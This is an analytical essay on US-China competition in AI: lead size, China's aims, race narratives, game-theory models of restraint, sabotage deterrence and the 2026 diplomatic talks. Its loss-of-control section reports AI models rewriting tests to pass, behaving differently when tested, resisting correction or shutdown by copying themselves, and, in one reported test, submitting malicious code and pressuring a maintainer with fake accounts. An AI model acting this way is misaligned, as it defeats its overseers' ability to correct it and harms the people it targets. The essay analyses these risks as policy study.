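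The strongest counterargument is that an attacker could combine these methods. If AI found 90 percent of the launchers, delayed orders to the rest and guided interceptors toward the few missiles that were launched, the attack might work even if each method was imperfect. A superintelligence might also invent better sensors, so it would be rash to say that AI can never undermine deterrence. But the attacker would still have to build and place those sensors and interceptors, which gives the rival time to notice.

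Fear of such a breakthrough could be dangerous long before one exists. A country that doubts its weapons would survive an attack may build more of them, put them on higher alert or let junior commanders launch them if they lose contact with headquarters. The country leading in AI could then face a greater risk of accidental war, even though its lead has not given it the ability to win a war.

The American atomic monopoly lasted from 1945 to 1949, much longer than current estimates of the lead in AI, yet in that time the Soviet Union consolidated its control of Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin. The United States had few bombs at first and did not want another world war. Sam Roggeveen of the Lowy Institute observes that being first mattered greatly during the Second World War, but that it is less clear how much coming second or third mattered in the Cold War. The value of a lead in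 AI may likewise depend on whether the two countries are at war.

Deterrence also leaves room for lesser disputes. Neither China nor the United States could credibly threaten nuclear war over every stolen document or lost export market. A lead in AI could bring real gains in these disputes even if neither country could threaten the other's survival.

### When a lead would be decisive

How long an advantage lasts depends on who builds the AI first and how quickly each side puts it to use. If the leader has a model *L* months before its rival and takes *a* months to put it to use, while the rival takes *b* months, the leader's advantage in use lasts *L* + *b* − *a* months. A six-month lead gives a six-month advantage if both sides adopt the model equally slowly. But if the United States has that lead and its forces need 18 months to field a system while Chinese forces need ten, China has it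 in use two months earlier. A good countermeasure can end the advantage sooner.

| Area | Negligible if | Useful if | Decisive if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | The rival adopts AI faster, or other work limits output | Firms turn the lead into higher productivity | AI improves and installs itself, and the rival can't copy it |
| Cyber operations | Both sides find and repair the same flaws | The leader repairs its systems first or gains timely intelligence | The leader can disable essential systems for long enough to impose its terms |
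| Intelligence and planning | Munitions, sensors or staff are the limit | Better decisions save time and weapons | The leader can destroy the rival's main forces before it adapts |
| Nuclear deterrence | Enough weapons survive to retaliate | The leader protects its own forces better | The leader can reliably prevent nearly all retaliation |

Success in the first three areas would probably not be enough for a decisive strategic advantage over a nuclear power. The leader would also need a way to prevent retaliation, or enough economic and political influence to make the rival give way without a fight. Sytsma's model suggests that even an extreme economic gap would take years to develop, so a lead that vanished within months could produce such a gap only if it set off growth that continued afterward.

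A lead of two to eight months therefore looks useful, especially for repairing software and gathering intelligence. It would be worth far more if AI began to do the work that now limits its use, such as testing software and building sensors. Until then, Washington could often gain as much by putting existing models to use six months sooner as by lengthening its lead by six months.

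## What the rival is trying to do

China could be racing the United States to build the most capable AI, giving that goal priority for money, chips and talent. It could instead be putting adoption first and worrying less about who has the best model, or different Chinese institutions could be pursuing different goals. If Beijing is racing, it will probably use any American slowdown to overtake the United States. If it mainly wants AI in factories and hospitals, an all-out American effort could start a race that China had not planned to join.

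### Signs that China puts adoption first

Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers want a general-purpose technology that will speed up manufacturing, health care, research and government services, and are not aiming for AGI (Chan, 2026, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*). Two months later, he called the Chinese "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled" in the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI 'race'?* (2026).

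Official Chinese writing mostly fits this description. The AI Plus opinions don't mention AGI or superintelligence, and the latest five-year plan includes only a pledge to "explore development paths" for general AI, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In the state newspaper People's Daily, China's main economic planning agency compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Beijing also wants every schoolchild to be AI-literate by 2030, according to The Business Times' *Inside China's drive to build an AI-native generation* (2026).

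China has domestic reasons to want this. Its workforce is ageing, and *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) points to weak demand at home.

Chinese companies also spend far less than American ones. Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Chan told the committee that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion between them in 2026, an average per company of about nine times Alibaba's annual rate. The Chinese state tends to fund AI in robots and other physical devices, known as "embodied AI", which is a key target of a new $138 billion national venture capital fund.

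But China could be spending little because it lacks the means to race rather than the desire. Chan attributes the Chinese approach partly to policy and partly to shortages of chips and capital. Those shortages also help explain why Chinese laboratories work so hard on efficiency. Alibaba and Moonshot, for example, have stored models' weights in four bits each, which takes a quarter of the memory that 16-bit weights need. This makes a model cheaper to deploy, but it also helps a laboratory that wants to reach the frontier with too few chips.

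Beijing's response to the H200 is better evidence, because it could have had more chips but chose to restrict imports. Only a small fraction of the chips Washington approved reached the mainland. A government that expected superintelligence by 2028 would probably have taken all it could get. Beijing may have distrusted American chips or wanted to protect Huawei's sales, but either concern implies a longer planning horizon. The evidence isn't conclusive, since Beijing let companies keep most of their allowance in data centres abroad.

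China puts AI adoption first, but it is unclear whether it is ahead of the United States. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* finds that surveys comparing adoption in the two countries contradict one another.

### Signs that China is racing

Some Chinese executives say they share their American rivals' goal of building AGI or superintelligence. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, gave a speech about reaching superintelligence (KrASIA, *Alibaba Cloud lays out vision for artificial superintelligence at Apsara Conference 2025*, 2025). Wu treated AGI as a starting point and promised to spend more than the $53 billion already committed (Zhang, *Alibaba Ramps Up AI Investment, Sees AGI as Starting Point*, 2025). The heads of DeepSeek and Zhipu have also said they are pursuing AGI.

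It is hard to know how seriously to take such statements. Afra Wang, writing for the newsletter ChinaTalk, describes a "faith gap" among Chinese technologists, who talk about AGI constantly but don't believe in it. Wu also runs Alibaba's cloud business, which would sell much of the computing that superintelligence requires.

The emphasis on robots is ambiguous too. Zhu Songchun, who leads a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, argue that true AGI must be able to act in the physical world. If Beijing's planners agree, their spending on robots could be an investment in AGI.

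Chan compares one Chinese effort to the Manhattan Project, but that effort is meant to make chips. Chinese companies supplied 41 percent of China's AI chips in 2025, whereas Nvidia had held at least 90 percent of the market before 2023. Huawei expected to make 750,000 of its latest AI chips in 2026, and Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, planned to deliver 500,000. China would need these chips for a race, but also to run AI agents for millions of ordinary customers.

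China's export of open-weight models suggests that it is seeking adoption more than dominance. Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing such models, and a country that expected its best model to bring it dominance would be unwise to give that model away. But a country that is behind has less to lose by giving its models away, so China might stop if it caught up.

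David Edelman of MIT, who handled cyber diplomacy in the Obama administration, reversed the usual contrast on the Brookings podcast, saying that the idea of a race is "more baked into the dynamic in China". American officials, Edelman said, use it more to justify policies after the fact. But Edelman also thinks that Chinese laboratories and the government are pursuing applications. A country can feel it is in a race for wealth and self-reliance without believing that the first to reach AGI wins.

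### One country, many competitors

Much of what looks like Chinese national strategy may come from companies trying to survive. In *Forged in a Knife Fight*, Lin (2026) argues that market forces drive China's AI industry as much as state direction does. China has about 5,100 AI firms, and Chinese commentators call the competition among them *neijuan*, or involution, in which everyone works harder without getting ahead.

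Lin describes price wars, poaching and provincial rivalry. In May 2024 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, cut the price of its Doubao model by 99 percent, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed within days. Two years later DeepSeek announced a permanent 75 percent cut for its V4 Pro. Companies offer millions to lure away one another's researchers. More than 30 provincial governments back their own favoured companies, sometimes ones based in other provinces. Anhui's AI plan gives competition with other regions, rather than national security, as the reason for its investments.

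This weakens some of the evidence about Beijing's aims. Beijing may welcome the foreign dependence on cheap Chinese models that the House committees warned about, but a company in a price war would cut its prices whether or not anyone in the government had a plan.

I think China is most likely doing both. Ministries push adoption, several laboratories are trying to reach the frontier, and provinces want a local champion. Beijing doesn't have to choose as long as the laboratories stay close to the frontier at a tolerable cost. It could also change its mind, and with more electricity, a larger chip industry and several capable laboratories, it could start racing in 2028 more easily than it could have in 2024.

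### How much a data centre can prove

Suppose that an American analyst thinks it equally likely that China is racing and that it is only deploying AI. Then satellite pictures show heavy spending on data centres. The analyst thinks such spending is 90 percent likely if China is racing and 60 percent likely if it is only deploying, because companies also need data centres to serve customers. By Bayes' rule, the probability that China is racing becomes

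(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.45 / 0.75 = 60 percent.

Suppose 100 countries are racing and 100 are only deploying AI. If 90 of the racing countries and 60 of the others build many data centres, then 90 of the 150 big builders are racing. Even alarming pictures of data centres should therefore raise the analyst's estimate of the chance that a rival is racing from 50 percent to only 60 percent.

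The strength of a sign is the ratio of the two likelihoods, here 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5. Each independent sign of this strength multiplies the odds by 1.5, so the analyst would need six of them to become more than 90 percent sure. But signs are often not independent. For example, Wu promised superintelligence and announced higher spending at the same conference, and an analyst who counted these as two independent signs would become too confident.

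The absence of a sign of racing can be just as weak as evidence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites the lack of nuclear-style secrecy as a reason to doubt that a race is under way, and Transformer cites the lack of any concerted move to centralise compute. Suppose the probability that China is racing starts at 50 percent, and that Beijing would have centralised compute by now with a probability of 30 percent if it were racing and 2 percent if it were not. Centralisation would raise the probability of racing to 94 percent, but its absence lowers it only to 42 percent, since even a racing China would probably not have centralised compute yet.

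These likelihoods are made up, and real analysts would disagree about them. But if two officials drew opposite conclusions from the same satellite picture, writing down their likelihoods could help them see where they differ.

### How American aims look from Beijing

An analyst in Beijing has the same problem judging American aims, and more alarming evidence. American companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year and say openly that they want superintelligence. The White House promises dominance, and Washington has restricted China's access to chips since 2022. Yet Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong", and the same administration offered China better chips. In the United States, too, the laboratories may be racing toward superintelligence while trade policy is mostly about selling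 technology.

American proposals for using a lead in AI are unlikely to reassure Beijing. In a 2024 essay, Dario Amodei described a strategy in which allied democracies would scale up AI quickly and restrict their rivals' access to chips. As Transformer summarises it, authoritarian countries could become liberal democracies and share AI's economic benefits, or face a superior AI-enhanced military. The Communist Party would see that as a plan to remove it from power.

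The party already worries about its hold on power. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, who heads China's Ministry of State Security, publicly warned that AI could serve "cognitive warfare against China" and threaten its political and ideological security. *Preventing AI Doomsday? PRC AI Policy* (Cowhig, 2026) lists translations of recent Chinese writing, including a piece on keeping AI training data ideologically pure and a Marxist critique of accelerationism, the belief that technology should advance as fast as possible. VandeHei concludes that China's leaders worry more about AI turning on them than on humanity. If so, American warnings about rogue superintelligence may persuade them less than evidence that such a system would not obey the party either.

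Chinese state media repeat Beijing's cooperative message to foreign audiences. China Daily's *China's open-weight AI a boon for the world* (2026) praises open models for keeping AI out of the sole control of "corporate tech giants". Chen and Gu's *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, reports that Xi Jinping told a Shanghai conference that "human wisdom and international consensus" should guide AI. Beijing would probably send this message whether or not it was racing, so the message is also weak evidence.

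### How belief in a race can start one

A security dilemma arises when one state's efforts to protect itself make another feel less safe and respond in kind, even if neither wants a conflict. In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when states can't tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. AI comes close to meeting the second condition, because the same chips can be used to run hospital software or to look for flaws in another country's power grid.

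The data-centre example shows how the dilemma could work. Suppose that both countries are only deploying AI, and that each will start racing if it thinks the other is more than 55 percent likely to be racing. Each starts at 50 percent, sees the other's data centres, raises its estimate to 60 percent and begins to race. Both estimates were wrong at the time, but a year later both countries are racing, and officials on each side can say that the threat was real all along.

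Something similar may have happened with chips. In 2014, before the American controls, China set out to become a leader in every major part of the industry by 2030. But Chan told the committee that the controls of the first Trump administration and of 2022–23 sent "shockwaves" through the Chinese system and made self-sufficiency a priority. Edelman wonders whether Xi would have found domestic support for such an expensive project without the controls, and admits that we may never know. The resulting factories can look to Washington like proof that China was racing from the start. *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* warns of a "snowball effect" in which a cornered China looks for leverage elsewhere, possibly around Taiwan.

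Belief in a race can also weaken the people who might slow it. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House published its AI Action Plan in 2025. One Chinese participant said the plan's opening line about a race for global dominance made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

### Who tells the race story

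The worry that talk of an AI race could itself be dangerous predates ChatGPT. In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the risks of the story from those of an actual race, though both could lead developers to cut corners on safety. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh has since argued that American-linked actors "almost entirely constructed and promoted" the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes a related argument that the actual race to AGI is mostly between US-based companies.

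In a 2026 paper, Ó hÉigeartaigh, the journalist Yi-Ling Liu and two co-authors traced how technology companies have used the story, and Liu drew on that research for an article in Transformer. In 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". When the White House asked for advice on its Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every proposal. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) finds similar arguments about foreign competition in the submissions from Anthropic and Google.

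Companies cite competition with China to support opposite policies. Anthropic says it calls for tighter chip controls, while Nvidia says America wins by selling its technology to the world. Each company recommends a policy that suits its business. In a review of the literature on an "AI cold war", He and Heeks found critics who say the narrative exaggerates China's abilities and benefits technology firms and defence contractors.

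Interested parties can still be right. If companies would warn about China just as often whether or not it was racing, their warnings aren't evidence either way, and someone who put the chance of a race at 50 percent should keep it there. The research is a good reason to discount the warnings, but it doesn't show that China isn't racing. Liu accepts that some advocates are sincere. Ferguson (2026), a historian at the Hoover Institution, also sees two barely controlled races, one among companies and one between the superpowers.

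The story may have been mostly fiction in 2017 but may describe more of China's behaviour now, partly because Washington acted on it.

### Observations that would separate the hypotheses

The most useful observations are those that would be common under one hypothesis and rare under the other.

| What to watch | If China is racing | If it puts adoption first | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of compute | Beijing pools several firms' chips for one laboratory | Firms and provinces keep their own | No concerted pooling |
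| Foreign chips | Laboratories may buy all they can | Beijing limits imports to help Chinese chipmakers | Beijing limited H200 imports |
| Secrecy | The state hides the best models and methods | Laboratories keep publishing | Most leading models are open |
| Use of new compute | Mostly training and AI research | Mostly serving customers | Hard to see from outside |
| State funds | Very large training runs | Robots and other applications | Robots are a key target |
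| Official targets | A date for AGI | Dates for adoption | Dates for adoption |

Pooled compute would be the clearest sign of a race, because companies that compete as fiercely as Lin describes would be unlikely to share chips unless Beijing made them. Secrecy is harder to interpret, because a laboratory might stop releasing its weights just to get customers to pay. It would be stronger evidence if the state ordered several laboratories to close their models at once and their researchers stopped publishing. Beijing has reportedly already told AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States, which hints at caution.

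Outsiders could learn a lot about a rival's aims if they could measure how its laboratories divide their chips between training and serving customers. A laboratory that used 80 percent of its new chips for research while turning customers away would be acting as if it were in a race. Companies rarely publish such figures, so intelligence agencies would have to estimate them from staff, electricity use or leaked accounts.

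Some American decisions don't depend on China's aims. A Chinese laboratory that only wants to sell a good coding assistant may still release a model that can break into banks' computer systems, so the United States should repair its software regardless. Beijing's aims matter more for whether it would accept limits on frontier AI. If China puts adoption first, it would give up less by agreeing to limits, provided it could keep using the models it already had.

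## Whether the technology can be controlled, and the case for limits agreed with a rival

A country could build the best AI and then lose control of it, in which case being first would bring no gain and the rival might suffer too. This fifth uncertainty affects whether a government should want to agree on limits with an adversary. If the winner couldn't count on controlling its system, holding back might serve a country's own interests, provided the rival held back too. Otherwise, it would mean giving up the benefits of winning.

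### How a winner could lose control

The alignment problem is the difficulty of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. Developers train models partly by rewarding good results, and capable models often find unintended ways to earn the reward. A programming agent might, for instance, rewrite the test it is supposed to pass. Rewards also depend on what a model does and reveal little about why, so two models can behave identically in training but differently once people rely on them. Frontier models can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes change their behaviour, so good test results are weaker evidence of alignment than they seem.

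In October 2026 Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung argued in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a country in an AI race runs three risks. Its rival may overtake it, the race may start a war, and the winner may lose control of the AI it has built. The first two are familiar from earlier arms races. The third arises because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without interruption, so even a superintelligence that isn't hostile would have reason to resist correction if its goals were slightly wrong. Its makers might be unable to switch it off, because it could copy itself elsewhere or persuade people not to.

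Experts disagree about how likely this is. In a 2023 survey that the paper cites, 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. A 2023 review of the evidence concluded that it was hard to be very confident either that such AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute had turned off the model's cyber safeguards, so the test doesn't show how the product behaves with customers. But a government racing to build a cyber weapon would probably turn them off too.

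On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be safely released. According to Axios, these models are far more powerful than the public ones and have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

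Outsiders can't examine these models to judge how serious the failures were. If the employees are right, part of the American lead consists of systems that nobody dares to use widely. Such systems add nothing to exports or adoption in factories. They could still speed up research inside the laboratory, which would extend the lead and perhaps increase the danger.

Racing makes loss of control more likely. It leaves less time to work on alignment, diverts money and staff to speed, and encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for rivals to share what they learn about safety. The least cautious developer may also decide the outcome for everyone. If five laboratories each have a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging an unsafe system to be safe, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one does so is about 41 percent (1 − 0.9^5).

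Some people think the danger means the United States should race harder. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a healthy lead could be partly "cashed in" for extra safety work, much as Amodei later did. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes China would not attack before the United States reached superintelligence, and that Washington would choose to use its lead for safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration would do so.

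### A two-state example

A simple game shows how much the danger has to matter before restraint makes sense. Two countries each choose whether to race or hold back. Winning is worth 1, losing −0.5, mutual restraint 0, and a disaster −10 to both. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. Racing by either country or both brings disaster with probability *p*. A country's average results are then:

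- if both race, (1 − *p*) × (0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.5) − 10*p* = 0.25 − 10.25*p*
- if it races alone, (1 − *p*) × 1 − 10*p* = 1 − 11*p*
- if it holds back while the other races, (1 − *p*) × (−0.5) − 10*p* = −0.5 − 9.5*p*

| | *p* = 1 percent | *p* = 5 percent | *p* = 20 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race alone | 0.89 | 0.45 | −1.20 |
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | 0.15 | −0.26 | −1.80 |
| Hold back alone | −0.60 | −0.98 | −2.40 |

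When the danger *p* is below about 2.4 percent, 0.25 − 10.25*p* is above zero and both countries prefer a mutual race to mutual restraint, so neither has a reason to negotiate limits.

Between 2.4 and about 9.1 percent, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, since each country does better by racing whatever the other does. In this range, a promise to hold back is worth little unless someone can detect and punish cheating.

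When *p* is above 9.1 percent, 1 − 11*p* is negative, so a country no longer wants to race alone. Mutual restraint is stable if each side trusts the other. But a country that expects its rival to race still does better by racing too, because it faces the danger either way and might at least win. Two countries that both want restraint can therefore end up racing out of mistrust.

The trust each country needs in its rival falls quickly as the danger, *p*, rises. At *p* = 10 percent, a country should hold back only if it is at least 87 percent sure that its rival will too. At *p* = 20 percent, it needs to be only 33 percent sure. Evidence that AI is hard to control could therefore help diplomacy even if it did not improve relations between the two governments.

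These thresholds depend on invented payoffs. If disaster is −100, as it might be for someone who expects human extinction, racing alone stops being attractive at a *p* of only 1 percent. A leader who fears defeat more will need more trust. If losing is as bad as disaster, at −10, the trust needed at *p* = 20 percent rises from 33 to 79 percent. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, recall the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind.

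The game also assumes that a second racer adds no danger. Suppose instead that each racing country brings its own independent 10 percent chance of disaster. A country whose rival is racing then gets −1.70 by joining in and −1.45 by staying out, so it should stay out even if it doesn't trust its rival. Anyone deciding whether to join a race therefore needs to know how much risk a second project would add. It would add little if the winner's system were the only one powerful enough to cause a disaster.

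Other omissions make cooperation look harder or easier than it is. The two governments may disagree about *p*. If Washington thinks it is 20 percent and Beijing thinks it is 5, Beijing will be tempted to break an agreement that Washington wants. But countries can also slow down gradually, respond to what the other did last month, and offer trade concessions in return for restraint, all of which make cooperation easier. In the United States, companies are running the race, and their owners get much of the gain from winning but would suffer only a small part of the harm from a disaster.

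### When knowing a rival's progress makes a race more dangerous

Racing carries a fixed risk in the two-state game, but in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman let the competitors choose how much risk to take. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score builds the AI, and the probability that the AI is safe equals that team's safety level.

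Teams also differ in enmity, *e*, which ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it regards a rival's victory as no better than a disaster. Each team values its own safe win at 1, a rival's safe win at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by cutting its own safety below *s* − *d*. Winning this way is worth almost *s* − *d* to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The follower therefore has no reason to cut its safety to win if *s* is no more than *d*/*e*. A leader that is 0.3 ahead of a bitter enemy (*e* = 1) can set its safety no higher than 0.3 without giving the follower a reason to do so, which leaves a 70 percent chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.5, the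 limit rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster drops to 40 percent.

Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that information makes the race more dangerous. For two bitter enemies whose capabilities are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.5, the model gives these averages:

| What the teams know | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Neither team's capability | 25 percent |
| Only their own | 50 percent |
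| Both | 52 percent |

A team that knows neither its own capability nor its rival's chooses a moderate level of safety, because a deep cut might be unnecessary. A team that knows it is weak cuts safety sharply to compensate, and stronger teams have to take that into account. When both teams' capabilities are public, a close race pushes the leader toward no safety at all.

Although the average doesn't show it, knowledge sometimes reduces the danger. When the gap is more than 0.75, which happens a quarter of the time, the leader is under less pressure, and the chance of disaster is below the 25 percent it would be without that knowledge. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager extended this kind of analysis to states in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), and found that information can raise or lower the danger depending on the race. A state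 has reason to cut corners if it learns that a rival is close behind or just ahead, but loses that reason if it learns that the rival is far behind or isn't racing at all.

Learning that a rival is far behind doesn't guarantee that anyone will slow down. The Manhattan Project was started out of fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb. By the end of 1944 the Allies had learned that Germany was nowhere near building one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos, but the project continued.

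If the American lead is two to eight months, as the better estimates suggest, the race is probably in the range where precise knowledge of the other side's capabilities is dangerous. That favors sharing safety methods before sharing details of what each side's best models can do. It is a weaker argument against treaty inspections, because the treaty would limit how far either side could cut safety in response.

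### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Countries that don't trust each other might hold back out of fear instead. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. The threat of sabotage by rivals would deter any state from seeking dominance through superintelligence. Rivals could start with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run, then move to open cyberattacks on data centres or power plants, and bomb the data centres as a last resort.

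The proposal is attractive because it needs no treaty or trust and uses abilities that the major powers already have. Sabotage can also stay below the level of war. Iran did not go to war after the Stuxnet computer worm destroyed about 1,000 of its centrifuges around 2010, but Iran, unlike the major powers, had no nuclear weapons.

The payoffs from the two-state game give a rough idea of when a threat of sabotage would be credible. Suppose that sabotage fully stops the rival's project, returning the payoff to 0, but has a probability *w* of starting a catastrophic war with a payoff of −10. If the rival were certain to control its AI, doing nothing would have a payoff of −0.5, so sabotage would be worthwhile only if *w* were below 5 percent. If the rival's project had a 20 percent chance of ending in disaster, the payoff from doing nothing would fall to −2.4, and a state would accept a risk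 of war of up to 24 percent. The threat therefore becomes more credible as AI becomes harder to control, and the crises it could cause become more dangerous.

Critics doubt that sabotage would stop a project. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue this in a 2025 article, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Rendall and colleagues think it unclear whether cyberattacks would succeed, and find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's seemingly harmless computing. But they think a state might risk war if it could see an intelligence explosion under way, as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

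Nuclear deterrence works partly because an attack is obvious. A laboratory that is automating its own research is harder to detect, because from orbit it looks much like one that is serving more customers. If states wait for clear evidence, they may act too late, and if they act on suspicion, they may bomb a data centre that was running chatbots. Even a successful attack may delay the work by only a few months, because the laboratory can keep copies of its weights elsewhere and resume on other chips.

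Fear of sabotage would also change how countries build AI. They would spread out their data centres, put some underground and restrict who knew about them. This would make a later agreement harder to verify. The theory of Hendrycks and colleagues is a plausible description of what a frightened government might do, but it is much weaker as a plan for stability. Deterrence depends on both sides knowing what will provoke an attack, and no government has announced a red line.

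### The talks of 2026

The American and Chinese governments have started to talk about AI, though they have agreed on little so far. An earlier attempt, in Geneva in May 2024, suffered from mismatched delegations. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

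A few days after Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry said that the two leaders had agreed to hold government talks on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). They did not settle who would take part or in what format. Trade negotiators were now handling most AI issues, according to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai that cited Reuters, and in the analysts' view the talks were likely to lean toward matters such as export controls. Trade officials meet often, so the channel is fairly reliable. But officials who negotiate over safety and chips together may be tempted to trade one for the other.

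Even the summit's general terms were ambiguous. Both governments claimed to have achieved "strategic stability", but *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) compared their accounts and found that they meant different things by it.

Xi came to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The two sides established a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November, and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The Americans said that both countries would now call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese text, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), uses only "AI". The difference matters because it leaves open whether the dialogue covers ordinary chatbots or only systems far beyond them.

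Neither government defined what counts as an incident, and it was also unclear what each side would tell the other, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Before the summit, the Americans had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. That would include an AI-driven attack on a power grid, but it might not include the kind of failure Axios described, in which a model resists control inside a laboratory. Such a failure could be the more important warning, but a government can report it only if the laboratory has disclosed it.

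The White House immediately set limits on the talks. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, insisted that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", and Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. China's foreign minister, Wang, described a broader aim of working together to prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026).

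The two armed forces had not yet concluded a memorandum on crisis communication, but they also agreed to do so "as soon as possible". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, but quoted analysts who thought the working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy similarly argue in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before the first crisis comes. This is a good reason to value the channel even without definitions, since officials who have never spoken will find it hard to explain during a crisis that a cyberattack came from a runaway program and not from their government.

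On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi's call to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control, but does not mention an understanding about military operations. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) describes contrasting positions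 at the meeting, with Trump warning that regulation could hamper innovation. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither side has explained how the military understanding will work.

| Meeting | What was agreed | Left undefined | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Government talks on AI | Participants, agenda and format | Not needed for talks |
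| Washington, September | Regular dialogue; channel for incidents | What counts as an incident and what to report | None announced |
| Shenzhen, November | Humans in major military operations, by the American account | "Major" and "involved" | None announced |

Because the Shenzhen understanding leaves important words undefined, both armed forces could probably keep all their present plans and claim to respect it. An officer who approves a list of 1,000 targets in an hour is involved, but has about four seconds for each. A swarm of drones that chooses its own targets after a general orders the attack might also comply, since a person launched the operation.

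### What each side could check

The promise made in Shenzhen, that a weapon must wait for a person's approval, is the hardest to verify. Satellites can count missile silos, but this rule may be a few lines of software, and the army could remove it the day after an inspector confirmed it was there.

Limits on training frontier models would be easier to check, at least for now, because training them requires large numbers of advanced chips. Inspectors could compare chip makers' sales records with the chips they find in data centres. Satellites can spot large buildings, power lines and cooling equipment. Inspectors could also examine records of how the chips had been used, although companies and armed forces would worry about exposing their secrets. Employees could report violations that monitoring equipment can't detect.

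The main long-term problem is that better algorithms reduce the number of chips a dangerous system needs. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a training run that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 11,000 in two years and 1,200 in four. A limit based on large data centres would gradually become less effective. For this reason, Rendall and colleagues doubt that restrictions on capability can last, and suggest that steering development toward systems that favour defenders may be more feasible.

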